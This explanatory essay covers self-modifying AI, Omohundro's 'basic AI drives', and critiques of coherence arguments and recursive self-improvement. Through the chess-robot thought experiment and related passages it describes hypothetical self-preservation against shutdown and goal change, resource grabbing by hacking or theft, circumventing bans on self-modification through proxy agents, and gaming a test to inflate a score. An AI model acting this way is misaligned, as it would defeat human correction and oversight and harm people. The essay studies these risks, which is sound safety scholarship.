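# Self-modifying AI and the full use of scarce resources

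## Self-modifying systems, goals and scarce resources

A self-modifying system is a program or machine that can change its own code, hardware, goal or learning method, or build the version that will replace it. Any such change counts as self-modification, even if it makes the system worse.

Much of the theory concerns where repeated self-modification leads. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal will have reasons to improve itself, to behave increasingly like the ideal decision-maker of economics, and to gather resources and use them efficiently. If he is right, a system with a harmless goal can still do harm, and any safety rule its builders give it must still work in every later version.

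### Agents, utility and resources

An agent is anything that chooses between actions according to how well they serve some goal. Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, gives it one goal, to win as many games as possible against good players. A utility function puts a goal like this into numbers: it assigns a number to every outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the robot, the number can simply be the count of games it wins. (To say that the robot "wants" to win is shorthand for this ranking. It implies nothing about feelings.)

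The robot can't know for certain what an action will bring, so it also needs probabilities. The expected utility of an action *a* is the utility of each possible outcome *o*, multiplied by the probability of that outcome, all added up:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An optimiser is a system that picks, at least approximately, the available action with the highest expected utility. The theory separates the agent's beliefs, P, from its preferences, U. If the robot learns that its next opponent is strong, it updates P but not U.

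Suppose the robot has time for 1,000 more games and wins 60% of them. If it just plays, its expected utility is 600. Or it could give up 100 games and spend the time rewriting its search algorithm, the procedure that looks ahead through possible moves. Say the rewrite has a 50% chance of lifting the win rate to 80% and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. The expected utility is then

0.5 × (900 × 0.8) + 0.5 × (900 × 0.6) = 360 + 270 = 630,

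so an optimiser rewrites. With only 500 games left, the same rewrite would yield 280 expected wins against 300 for just playing, and the optimiser would leave its code alone. The two options tie at 700 games. Omohundro's general point is that an improvement costs something once and pays off for the rest of the system's life, which is correct, but how much that matters depends on how much life there is.

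A resource is anything that pursuing a goal uses up or occupies, including computation and money. In a 2007 talk, published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro names four physical resources that underlie the rest: space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work). The marginal value of a resource is the gain in expected utility from one more unit of it. If an extra processor raised the robot's win rate from 60% to 61% over 1,000 games, its marginal value would be ten wins. A resource is scarce for a system as long as one more unit would still raise expected utility. Scarcity therefore depends on the goal as much as on the supply, so a warehouse full of processors can be scarce for one system while a single processor is more than enough for another.

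No real machine can work through every consequence of every action. Bounded rationality means choosing as well as limited computation, knowledge or reliability allows, which falls short of the optimum. Omohundro said in a November 2007 talk that almost any task in AI would be easy without computational limits, and that the central practical question is how to behave rationally within them.

### What a system can change

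The robot's methods include its search algorithm and the way it learns from games it has lost. It could also change its hardware by adding memory or faster chips. When either kind of change goes well, the robot keeps the same goal and gets better at achieving it.

A robot that values only chess has a reason to resist a change to its goal, even if the changed version would be perfectly content. If it came to value checkers as well, it would spend less time on chess, which is a loss by its present utility function.

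Finally, a system can create a successor, such as a later version, a copy or a new agent that carries on its work. The successor may have different methods, different hardware and a different goal, and the original can produce it without changing its own code. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, uses this to argue that simply forbidding self-modification won't work. Engineers might lock a system out of its machine code or give it a kind of revulsion against altering itself, but he expects a capable system to look for a way around either barrier. It could build proxy agents to run the computations it is forbidden to run, or add a layer of software on top of its own code and edit that layer instead. The argument is based on what a good planner would have reason to do, not on experiments, but it does show that a rule about source code covers only a small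 part of what a system can change.

### Improvement through an organisation

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which each improvement helps produce the next. *ReSI* (2026) describes two programs that do this fairly literally. STOP takes a program that uses a language model to improve code and runs that program on itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine repeatedly modifies its own code and tests each change on coding benchmarks.

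The loop can also run through a whole research organisation, without any model having to edit itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an arrangement of AI agents, human researchers, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure in which the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) mathematically develops Chan and colleagues' argument about a similar process, in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and that workforce builds better AI systems.

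AI companies already do part of this. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it delegates a growing share of AI development to its own models. According to figures from that post cited by Fortune (2026), Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. It says that it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

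Lines of code are weak evidence of a self-improvement loop. The loop sustains itself only if each gain in research ability adds enough future productivity to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain, a condition that *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls recursive criticality. Current evaluations measure parts of the loop, but the paper notes that they do not yet identify how better AI research ability affects the productivity of later development. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) says that if the loop did close, growth could in principle become hyperbolic, with the growth rate itself rising as capability rises. It adds that frictions in finite systems typically bend such a curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity. Nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research.

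### From Good to the chess robot

The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper include this proviso in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but Omohundro omits it when he quotes the passage in his talks.

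Good did not try to predict what the later machines would be like. Ultraintelligent machines would design them, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Omohundro thought he could guess quite a lot about them. On September 9, 2007, at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, he said he expected self-improving systems with very different designs to end up behaving alike. He granted that such a system looks like the least predictable thing imaginable, since you might understand today's version and not tomorrow's. But he argued that irrational choices waste resources, and that a system that can rewrite itself has a reason to remove whatever causes the waste. The accompanying paper, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007), derives four "drives" from this argument: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. *The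 Basic AI Drives*, which followed in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence, defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

The chess robot shows how these drives arise as instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve something else. Better search algorithms win more games from the same hardware. More computing power also wins more games, as does money for chess books and tutors, and nothing in the robot's utility function counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. The robot also has a reason to avoid being unplugged, even though nobody programmed it to fear being off, because it would win no more games. In the example above, where the robot's expected total was 630 wins, a 10% chance that an engineer switches it off before it starts would reduce that total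 by 63. Any precaution that removes the risk is therefore worth taking if it sacrifices fewer than 63 wins.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble with this logic, but that very smart people still argue vociferously against it. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves it searches. That seems right about ordinary chess programs, which represent boards and pieces but not wall sockets. Omohundro's argument needs a system that can model the future effects of its actions in the world, including effects on itself, a condition he states in his 2008 talk. The robot is therefore a thought experiment about a capable general planner with a narrow goal, and it tells us little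 about software that merely plays chess well.

### Three claims

Omohundro's reasoning, together with the worry about safety that it raises, comes down to three claims.

1. A system that can rewrite itself tends towards the best behaviour its computing power allows.
2. A system that behaves optimally puts every useful unit of a scarce resource to work.
3. A limit on what a system consumes, or its acceptance of correction, protects people only if it survives the system's own changes.

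People often accept or reject these as a package, which is a mistake, because each can fail while the others stand.

The tendency towards optimal behaviour could fail because removing a flaw would use more resources than it saves, as with the robot that had 500 games left. It could also fail because the system might be unable to tell a good change from a bad one. AI can also become more capable without becoming an optimiser. For example, a research organisation could produce a long series of stronger models, none of which maximises any single utility function. If someone built an optimiser directly, the claim about resources would apply to it even if it never changed its own code.

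The claim about resources depends on the system's goal. If the robot's utility were 1 once it had won at least one game and 0 otherwise, and it were certain that it had already won one, another processor would not raise its expected utility, and nothing would be scarce for it. Omohundro says "almost" any goal benefits from more resources. In his 2007 talk he suggests goals with built-in limits on resource use, though he thinks the pressure to acquire more would remain. The claim that a system would take resources from others, rather than just make full use of its own (allocated by what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle), needs a further argument about the disadvantages of taking them.

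Limits might not need to survive each revision if people could restore them afterwards. People could plausibly do this when a laboratory's staff approve each new model, but it is much less likely when a system revises itself faster than anyone can check. A limit may also survive without help if it is part of the goal, because the system then has the same reason to protect it as to protect the rest of the goal. Rules outside the goal are more worrying. So is corrigibility, the property of having no incentive to resist or provoke correction or shutdown, because a system that reasons like the chess robot does have an incentive to resist.

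### A practical project without an agreed picture

By late 2026 companies were openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, published in November, the AI researcher and game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026) names a startup devoted to it, Recursive, along with three others in the field (Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop) and the major AI companies. In a small test, he asked an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single high-level prompt, and when he asked for improvements it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The resulting model was far less capable than the one that built it. Conitzer takes the test as a sign that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps on its own, but says it does not establish that AI can supply radically new ideas.

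He then asks why anyone would take this risk, and models the choice as a game between two parties. Whoever starts recursive self-improvement gains 1, and each start inflicts an expected damage of *r* on both parties. At *r* = 1/4, both start and each ends up with 1/2. At *r* = 3/4, each still does better by starting whatever the other does, but both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. At *r* = 3/2, even a selfish player does better by not starting. But if a second start adds no danger beyond the first, then at *r* = 3/2 it is stable for neither to start and also for both to start, since a party that faces the damage anyway gains by starting too.

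All of this depends on *r*, and there is no agreement on what it covers. In October 2026 Conitzer attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, where his working group was asked to list conditions under which it would make sense to proceed. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from reducing cyber vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity. They also included making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. The group had trouble even defining the term, including whether it still applies if humans supply the hardware or approve each step.

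Conitzer thinks the deeper problem was that people had different outcomes in mind if the process didn't fizzle out. Some pictured a much more powerful version of present AI that hacks systems and proves theorems but mostly stays in the digital world. Others pictured AI that runs factories and launches probes but still reasons in terms people can follow. In a third outcome, the AI understands the world so differently that people could not give it useful feedback even if it asked. Omohundro's chess robot, which ends up wanting to build a spaceship in his 2007 talk, fits the second outcome. As Conitzer reads Anthropic's post, the company may not expect even that much. He is not sure how to argue that one outcome is more likely than another, or who has thought much about the question.

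## How self-improvement pushes a system towards optimal behaviour

Omohundro argues that self-improving systems end up behaving like optimisers. In his 2007 talk, he defines a vulnerability as anything that uses up a system's resources without benefit by the system's own standards. In his view, self-improvement would remove these vulnerabilities, and a system with none left must choose as an optimiser does. Critics have disputed both steps of this argument.

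### Loops and losing bets

Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will always think a short drive to another of these cities is worthwhile. If each drive costs $10 in fuel, they spend $30 on every full loop and end up where they started, and nothing in their preferences makes them stop.

Inconsistent beliefs also make a system lose resources. Suppose a system is 60% confident that a coin will land heads and also 60% confident that it will land tails. It will accept 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, and the same for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 however the coin lands. Omohundro calls this a Dutch bet. He thinks losses under uncertainty matter much more than losses from circular preferences, because most real decisions resemble a horse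 race, where nobody has objective odds and each bettor has to form an estimate from experience.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and later Savage, had derived the same picture of rational choice from axioms, which are conditions that a rational agent's preferences should meet. Omohundro saw that this was a weak basis for predicting AI, since a system that emerged from a complicated process might not obey them. He thought he could make a stronger case by showing that a system is worse off if it breaks them.

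Animals often waste time and energy on irrational behaviour. Omohundro describes a male bird that mistook its reflection in his car's shiny bumper for a rival. It attacked the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. Natural selection would have removed this flaw if the bird's ancestors had lived among shiny bumpers, but evolution only corrects mistakes in situations that actually arise. A self-improving system can look for flaws in its own design before they do it any harm. Omohundro therefore expects such systems to fit the economists' model of rational choice much better than people do. In the abstract of his 2007 paper, he presents this as established, writing that self-improvement "causes systems to converge" on the architecture behind von Neumann's economics.

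Designers can also push a system towards optimal behaviour without any self-modification. Omohundro (2013), *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, gives the example of Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Each interception uses two missiles at $50,000 apiece, so the control software shouldn't fire at every rocket. If interception always worked, it would be worth spending $100,000 to stop a rocket with a 1% chance of doing $20 million of harm, since the expected harm is $200,000. It would not be worth it if the chance were 0.1%, because the expected harm would be only $20,000. Engineers have good reason to make these trade-offs consistent when lives are at stake, and Omohundro thinks that leads them to build a system that approximately maximises expected utility.

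### What the optimum would cost

Exact optimisation is far too expensive. Suppose a system can receive *S* different sensations and take *A* different actions at each of *N* time steps. It has *A*^*N* possible sequences of actions and *S*^*N* possible sequences of sensations, each *N* steps long, so working through them directly takes on the order of

*N* × *S*^*N* × *A*^*N*

steps. With ten sensations, ten actions and ten time steps, that is 10 × 10^10 × 10^10 = 10^21. A machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 32,000 years. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each further time step multiplies the work by more than 100, so a machine a thousand times faster can look only one step further ahead. Clever algorithms do much better than this in environments with convenient structure. In most environments, though, Omohundro concludes that rational action has to be approximated.

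He needed a way to describe good approximations, and his answer was to move the optimising from the system to its designer. The designer has a utility function *U* and beliefs *P*, and chooses from a class *C* of machines with limited computing power. Each machine has a finite set of internal states, a rule for changing state when a sensation arrives, and a rule for picking an action in each state. The designer picks

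*m** = argmax over *m* in *C* of Σ *U*(*s*) × *P*(*s* | *m*),

where *s* is a whole history of sensations. In words, *m** is the machine whose behaviour gives the designer the highest expected utility. It doesn't have to calculate any expected utilities itself. It just runs, and it may well be irrational in places where rationality would cost too much. Omohundro calls such machines "rationally shaped". The model excludes stranger kinds of irrationality, such as agents that want to destroy their own resources or be wrong about the world, because nobody with a practical purpose would build them.

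The best design for a machine depends on how much computation the designer has available. With almost none, the machine does the same thing whatever happens. That is already optimal in a world that is just a line with food at the left end and electric shocks at the right, because the machine should always move left. With slightly more computation, the machine can respond to what it senses. In Omohundro's example, it lives on a grid with food at the centre and shocks round the edge. It senses only whether it is left or right of the centre and above or below it, and a short table of responses takes it to the food.

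Learning becomes worthwhile when the designer doesn't know everything about the world the machine will operate in. For example, if the machine faces two levers with unknown rewards, it should try both for a while and then settle on the one that seems better. With even more computation, the machine can remember particular episodes and deliberate, meaning it builds a model of the world and reasons about it to choose actions. If the designer can't tell which of several complicated worlds the machine will enter, and there is no room to store a full plan for each, the designer can give the machine compressed models and let it expand the right one when it finds out where it is.

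The next level is meta-reasoning, where a system manages its own thinking, for instance by deciding how long to spend on a problem. At the most advanced level, a self-improving system can model every part of its behaviour and redesign itself completely. Meta-reasoning is worthwhile only if the system will run for long enough, for the same reason that the chess robot with 500 games left had no use for a rewrite. In slides on this model, Omohundro says that a fully rational system would have no need to improve itself.

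Expected utility never falls as computing power grows, because a machine can leave the excess unused. Omohundro expects the curve of utility against computation to usually be concave, so each increment helps less than the last. The first increments capture the broad structure of the environment, and later ones add only fine detail. The curve goes flat once the machine is fully rational for its task.

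If computation uses up resources, the system should stop adding it sooner, at the point where the slope of the curve equals the value of the resources another unit would use. Suppose the chess robot expects 600 wins with one processor, 700 with two, 750 with three and 775 with four, and that renting each processor takes up playing time worth 30 wins. The second processor adds 100 wins and the third adds 50, but the fourth adds only 25, so the robot should stop at three. This also explains why insects persist alongside mammals, since in a simple enough niche a bigger brain uses more resources than it brings in.

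A system that improves itself in small steps could get stuck well short of the best design its resources allow. For example, if a fourth processor added nothing but a fifth made possible a search that doubled the win rate, a robot that checked one processor at a time would stop before trying the fifth.

There is a more basic gap between the model and the claim about self-improvement. The designer in the model is fully rational, with no limit on its own computation, whereas a self-improving system has to be its own designer. Omohundro's slides acknowledge the difference. The statement that self-improving minds converge on good approximations to the best mind for their computing resources appears there under the label "Conjecture". Nothing in the model proves it, because a limited system might not be able to find the best limited system, or to recognise it. (Gödel machines, which change their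 code only when they can prove that the change is worthwhile, are one response to the problem of recognition.)

### Does avoiding waste make an agent an optimiser?

A system that removed all its waste might still not be an optimiser. Many writers on AI safety have claimed that "coherence theorems" rule this out by showing that any agent that can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another by the agent's own standards and better in no respect. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems usually cited and found that none of them shows this.

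The best known is von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It proves that an agent behaves as an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that offers X to the same gamble with Y in X's place.
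- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

None of this involves wasted resources. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an alternative, but it covers only agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

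Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent has to choose between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If it were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. But it might still have no preference, in which case it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because the egg plus a dollar must get a higher number than the egg alone, and the album can't be equal to both.

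Such an agent might swap the egg plus a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar worse off. But its preferences don't force it to make the second swap. Thornley suggests that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy can't lose out because of the gaps in its preferences. If the agent also has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming and can think ahead, the policy will never require it to act against a preference.

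Thornley finds that Omohundro's 2007 derivation makes two errors by ignoring completeness and continuity. Completeness matters because an agent can avoid cycles of strict preference, as the driving loop gives it reason to do, and still not be an optimiser. The agent with the egg and the album is an example.

In a comment on Thornley's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah offered a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch between possible worlds and never loses money on a series of switches that ends where it began. Then if it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it won't pay to go from the third back to the first. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles. The theorem assumes completeness, as Shah had said himself, because the agent has a price for every switch. By the end they agreed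 on the mathematics but disagreed about whether people had been making a mistake or had just left an assumption unstated.

Thornley is right that the assumption needs an argument. Without completeness, Omohundro's reasoning supports only the claim that self-improvement leads towards systems that don't waste resources by their own standards, a larger class than optimisers.

Shah's own objection, which he first made in 2018, is that coherence alone places no constraint on what a system will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Bales (2023) illustrates this in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* with an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. The agent seems to have spent threepence to end up where it started. But it may value a banana most at the first swap, a carrot most at the second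 and an apple most at the third, in which case it has got exactly what it wanted. Likewise, the driver in Omohundro's loop might enjoy driving.

You can answer this by assuming that the driver values fuel and time only as means to something else, which would make the loop a waste. Omohundro makes this kind of assumption in his talk when he treats resources as things to convert into utility. It is reasonable for the chess robot, but it is an assumption about the robot's goal and doesn't follow from any coherence theorem. Shah concludes that an argument for AI risk also has to explain why the AI would be goal-directed. He thinks plausible explanations exist, though they don't come from coherence.

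### Is every flaw worth fixing?

Bales also thinks advanced AI probably wouldn't make itself unexploitable, since some successful institutions are exploitable. Suppose Alice and Bob, on a board of three, prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. By majority vote, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which is the same kind of loop as in the Palo Alto example. Companies face fierce competition and still let boards vote, so either the flaw rarely harms them or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

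A flaw does damage only if somebody exploits it or circumstances trigger it. An exploiter would have to know about the flaw, want to use it and be able to offer the right trades. Most real exploiters instead lie, as fraudsters do, or profit from knowing more than others, as skilled investors do. A perfectly coherent system would still be vulnerable to both, so a system might gain more from learning finance than from making its preferences coherent.

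Bales argues that a system stuck in the driving loop can't assume that a coherent successor will serve its present preferences better. To break the loop, the system has to give up at least one of its three preferences. Suppose it builds a successor that prefers Berkeley to Palo Alto. The successor will pay to drive from Palo Alto to Berkeley, a place the original likes less. The same problem arises whichever preference the system reverses, though only if the original cares where its successor ends up. Repairing the loop may still be the better choice, since driving in circles for ever would probably be worse than one unwanted trip. But a repair can have a drawback beyond the effort of making it, and Omohundro's argument leaves this out.

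Omohundro's own model of bounded systems supports the same conclusion. Suppose a flaw would deprive the chess robot of 100 wins if an opponent exploited it, and the chance of that is one in a thousand. The expected loss is a tenth of a win. If finding and fixing the flaw takes as long as a game, the robot should leave it in. A system that is as good as its resources allow will therefore contain many flaws that aren't worth fixing, which is hard to reconcile with the picture of a system that finds and fixes every vulnerability before it does any harm.

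Bales keeps the weaker claim that human effort, competition between systems and AI's own contributions to AI development will push advanced systems closer to maximising expected utility, particularly in situations they often meet and where exploitation is a real danger. He isn't convinced that AI systems will modify themselves for this purpose, which was the mechanism in Omohundro's early work. Bales's claim seems about right, and it preserves most of what makes Omohundro's conclusion worrying, because a system can be very good at acquiring money and computers without having consistent preferences about unlikely bets.

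Bales also gives up continuity. An agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of some disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a 0.01% chance or any smaller one. This violates continuity, but the agent never suffers a guaranteed loss, so the exploitation argument doesn't rule it out. Bales differs from Thornley on completeness. He suspects the argument works if the aim is just to model how a system behaves, while Thornley asks whether the system would actually decide by maximising expected utility.

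### Convergent rationality

All of this concerns systems that already pursue goals and can reason about themselves. Krueger (2019), in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, asks whether systems that start without these abilities would acquire them. He uses "convergent rationality" for the idea that AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent, where rational means choosing actions for their consequences.

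Krueger, a machine learning researcher, gives the example of a program that learns to classify images. If 5% of the test images are too blurry for anyone to identify, the best possible score is 95%. A program that pursued accuracy by any available means would replace the test with one full of easy pictures and score 100%. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning algorithms don't seem to do this even when they have the opportunity. One could say that they lack information about the strategy, or that their design prevents them from considering it. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that this limitation would disappear with enough capacity and enough pressure to perform.

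Krueger suspects that this is wrong. He thinks a system might improve itself indefinitely without crossing into a different kind of reasoning, just as you can keep adding one to a number without reaching infinity. If so, designers could make a system very intelligent and keep it safe by limiting its rationality, for instance by building it to care only about the near future. He doesn't rely on this, though, because a system can sometimes recover an ability that its designers left out. He recalls an example in which an agent without memory learned to store information in the state of its surroundings. One of his readers remembered a simulated robot that stored information in the position of its arms after its memory was wiped. Neither could find the source, but another reply pointed to an OpenAI blog post about Roboschool, the company's software for simulating robots. The robot example illustrates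 the concern, but it is weak evidence about advanced AI.

The replies to Krueger's post disagree. One commenter imagines an agent that is perfectly rational except that it is certain 51 is a prime number, and no evidence can change its mind. If it builds a successor, it has no reason to wire the belief in, because it expects any competent reasoner to discover that 51 is prime. The successor instead finds that 51 is 3 × 17, so the flaw disappears even though the original agent could never have recognised it. This argument works for mistaken beliefs about checkable facts, but it gives no reason to expect a successor to correct a goal or a deliberately short time horizon, because it has nothing to check them against.

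Another commenter thinks a system's goals and inclinations may drift as it learns or reprograms itself, but that no systematic force pushes them in a particular direction. This commenter still expects dangerous agents to appear, because people have goals in the world and an agent is often the best tool for reaching them. A further reply is that anyone whose safety plan depends on AI not becoming more rational needs strong evidence that it won't, and even a 1% chance that it will might be too much.

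Arbital's *Convergent strategies of self-modification*, a short entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, attributes subgoals about its own code only to an agent that chooses actions for their consequences and understands that it has code and that the code affects its success. Omohundro's argument also assumes such an agent, whereas Krueger asks how a system would become one. The entry also describes a less deliberate route, in which optimising for one thing changes some internal property that happens to help, even though the system has no model of the connection. Training could plausibly produce consistent, goal-directed behaviour in this way well before a system had thought about its own design.

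Recent work cited in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) indicates that the rationality of existing language models' answers varies substantially between models and responds to design choices. The paper proposes training penalties that fall to zero exactly when some set of consistent beliefs or preferences could explain a model's behaviour. If these work, developers could make models more coherent directly, without self-modification, but would still have to decide what the models coherently pursued. This fits Krueger's view that rationality is largely a design choice, at least so far, but doesn't show whether that would remain true of a system that was redesigning itself.

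### Does improvement feed on itself?

Self-improvement might push a system towards optimal behaviour, but the push could fade before the system gets very far. How far it gets depends partly on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. Economists have studied the same question about research in general, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to AI.

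They ask when progress would become a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI keeps improving faster without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. They focus on algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers can reach the same capability with less computation. Existing efficiency affects further gains directly, because old ideas can make new ones easier or harder to find. It also affects them through AI itself, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms.

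Greater efficiency can speed up discovery both directly and through more capable AI. Each effect can be measured as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates on its own if the two elasticities add up to more than 1. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up discovery by 0.5% directly and by 0.3% through AI. The total is 0.8, so discovery speeds up by less than efficiency rises, and the growth rate of efficiency falls. If the effect through AI rose to 0.7%, the total would be 1.2 and the growth rate would climb. In traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, which is why steady progress there has needed more and more researchers. The ability of machines to design better machines is therefore not enough on its own to produce Good's intelligence explosion.

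To compare this with data, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They rearrange the condition into a product of three factors:

return to research × research effort gained per point of capability × points of capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Judging by past models, the last factor is about 6.5, so a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. The middle factor then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold if switching to the newer model made the company's research 15%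 more productive.

The best available estimate is a productivity gain of about 9% a point. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI was speeding up engineers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, whereas 15% a point would compound to roughly a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it is based on people's impressions of their own work. They conclude that AI progress was probably not accelerating by itself over this period.

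That conclusion is about an average, and the gains probably weren't even. If the whole fourfold increase had come in the last eight of those 16 points, the gain would be about 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Nobody has data good enough to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect has been growing, and they don't exclude a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The threshold is also uncertain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than they did in 2024 and algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, the return to research is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15%.

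Much also depends on whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10% of its research and development computing in 2024 for final training runs and the other 90% for experiments. If every new idea needs a large experiment to test it, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of those colleagues, tried in 2025 to estimate how well research labour can replace experimental computing from how companies responded to changes in relative prices, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,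 twice the computing power, or both.

Progress may also come in spurts. If a system splits its computation equally between two processes and AI can improve just one of them, even eliminating the computation that process needs only doubles overall efficiency, because the other process becomes the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think that AI could rapidly get better at optimising code and algorithms without a similar acceleration in its other abilities. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check.

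*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and finds that nearly all of them study improvement against a fixed, external measure of quality. Very few systems also rewrite the measure. The reported gains are strongest where a formal checker or a test can verify the result, as in mathematics and coding, and weakest where a model has only its own judgement. An influential study cited in the survey found that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes makes their answers worse.

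Another study in the survey looked at nine language models that repeatedly revised their own literary translations between seven pairs of languages. The revisions improved fluency and style, but did much less for accuracy. They moved the text towards the way the revising model would normally write, and often left the draft's mistakes in place. The models were revising text rather than redesigning themselves, so the study tests Omohundro's conjecture only indirectly. But it does show repeated self-improvement settling somewhere other than the optimum, because the models couldn't tell which changes were good.

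## How a self-modifying system decides which changes to make

Every self-modifying system needs a way of telling good changes from bad ones, which is what the language models that revised their own translations lacked. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, divide a round of self-improvement into three steps. The system generates candidate changes, a selection rule picks one of them (call it Δ), and the system commits to it, so that its present state *S*ₜ becomes

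*S*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*S*ₜ, Δ).

Whether the new state is better than the old one depends on the selection rule, not on this formula. A strict rule rejects many good changes along with the bad ones, while a lax rule lets in mistakes, which can compound as later changes build on them.

### Approval by proof

The strictest rule requires a mathematical proof that a change is worth making. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that follows this rule. It can rewrite any part of its own software, including its proof searcher, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

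The machine starts with a program *p* that has two parts: an ordinary problem solver, which may be quite poor, and a proof searcher. Its utility is the total reward it can expect between now and the end of its life at time *T*:

*u*(*s*, *Env*) = E[ Σ *r*(τ), for τ from now to *T* | *s*, *Env* ]

Here *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* is the state of its environment, and *r*(τ) is the reward at step τ. This utility function accounts for the time spent searching for proofs, because the machine could have used that time for something else.

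The proof searcher reasons from six groups of axioms, which describe:

- how the hardware changes from one step to the next
- the rewards the machine can receive, and the costs of its computations and actions
- whatever its designers know about how the environment responds
- the standard rules of arithmetic, probability and the handling of strings of symbols
- the machine's initial state, including the program *p* itself
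- the utility function.

A program can contain a full description of itself without circularity. Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own code.

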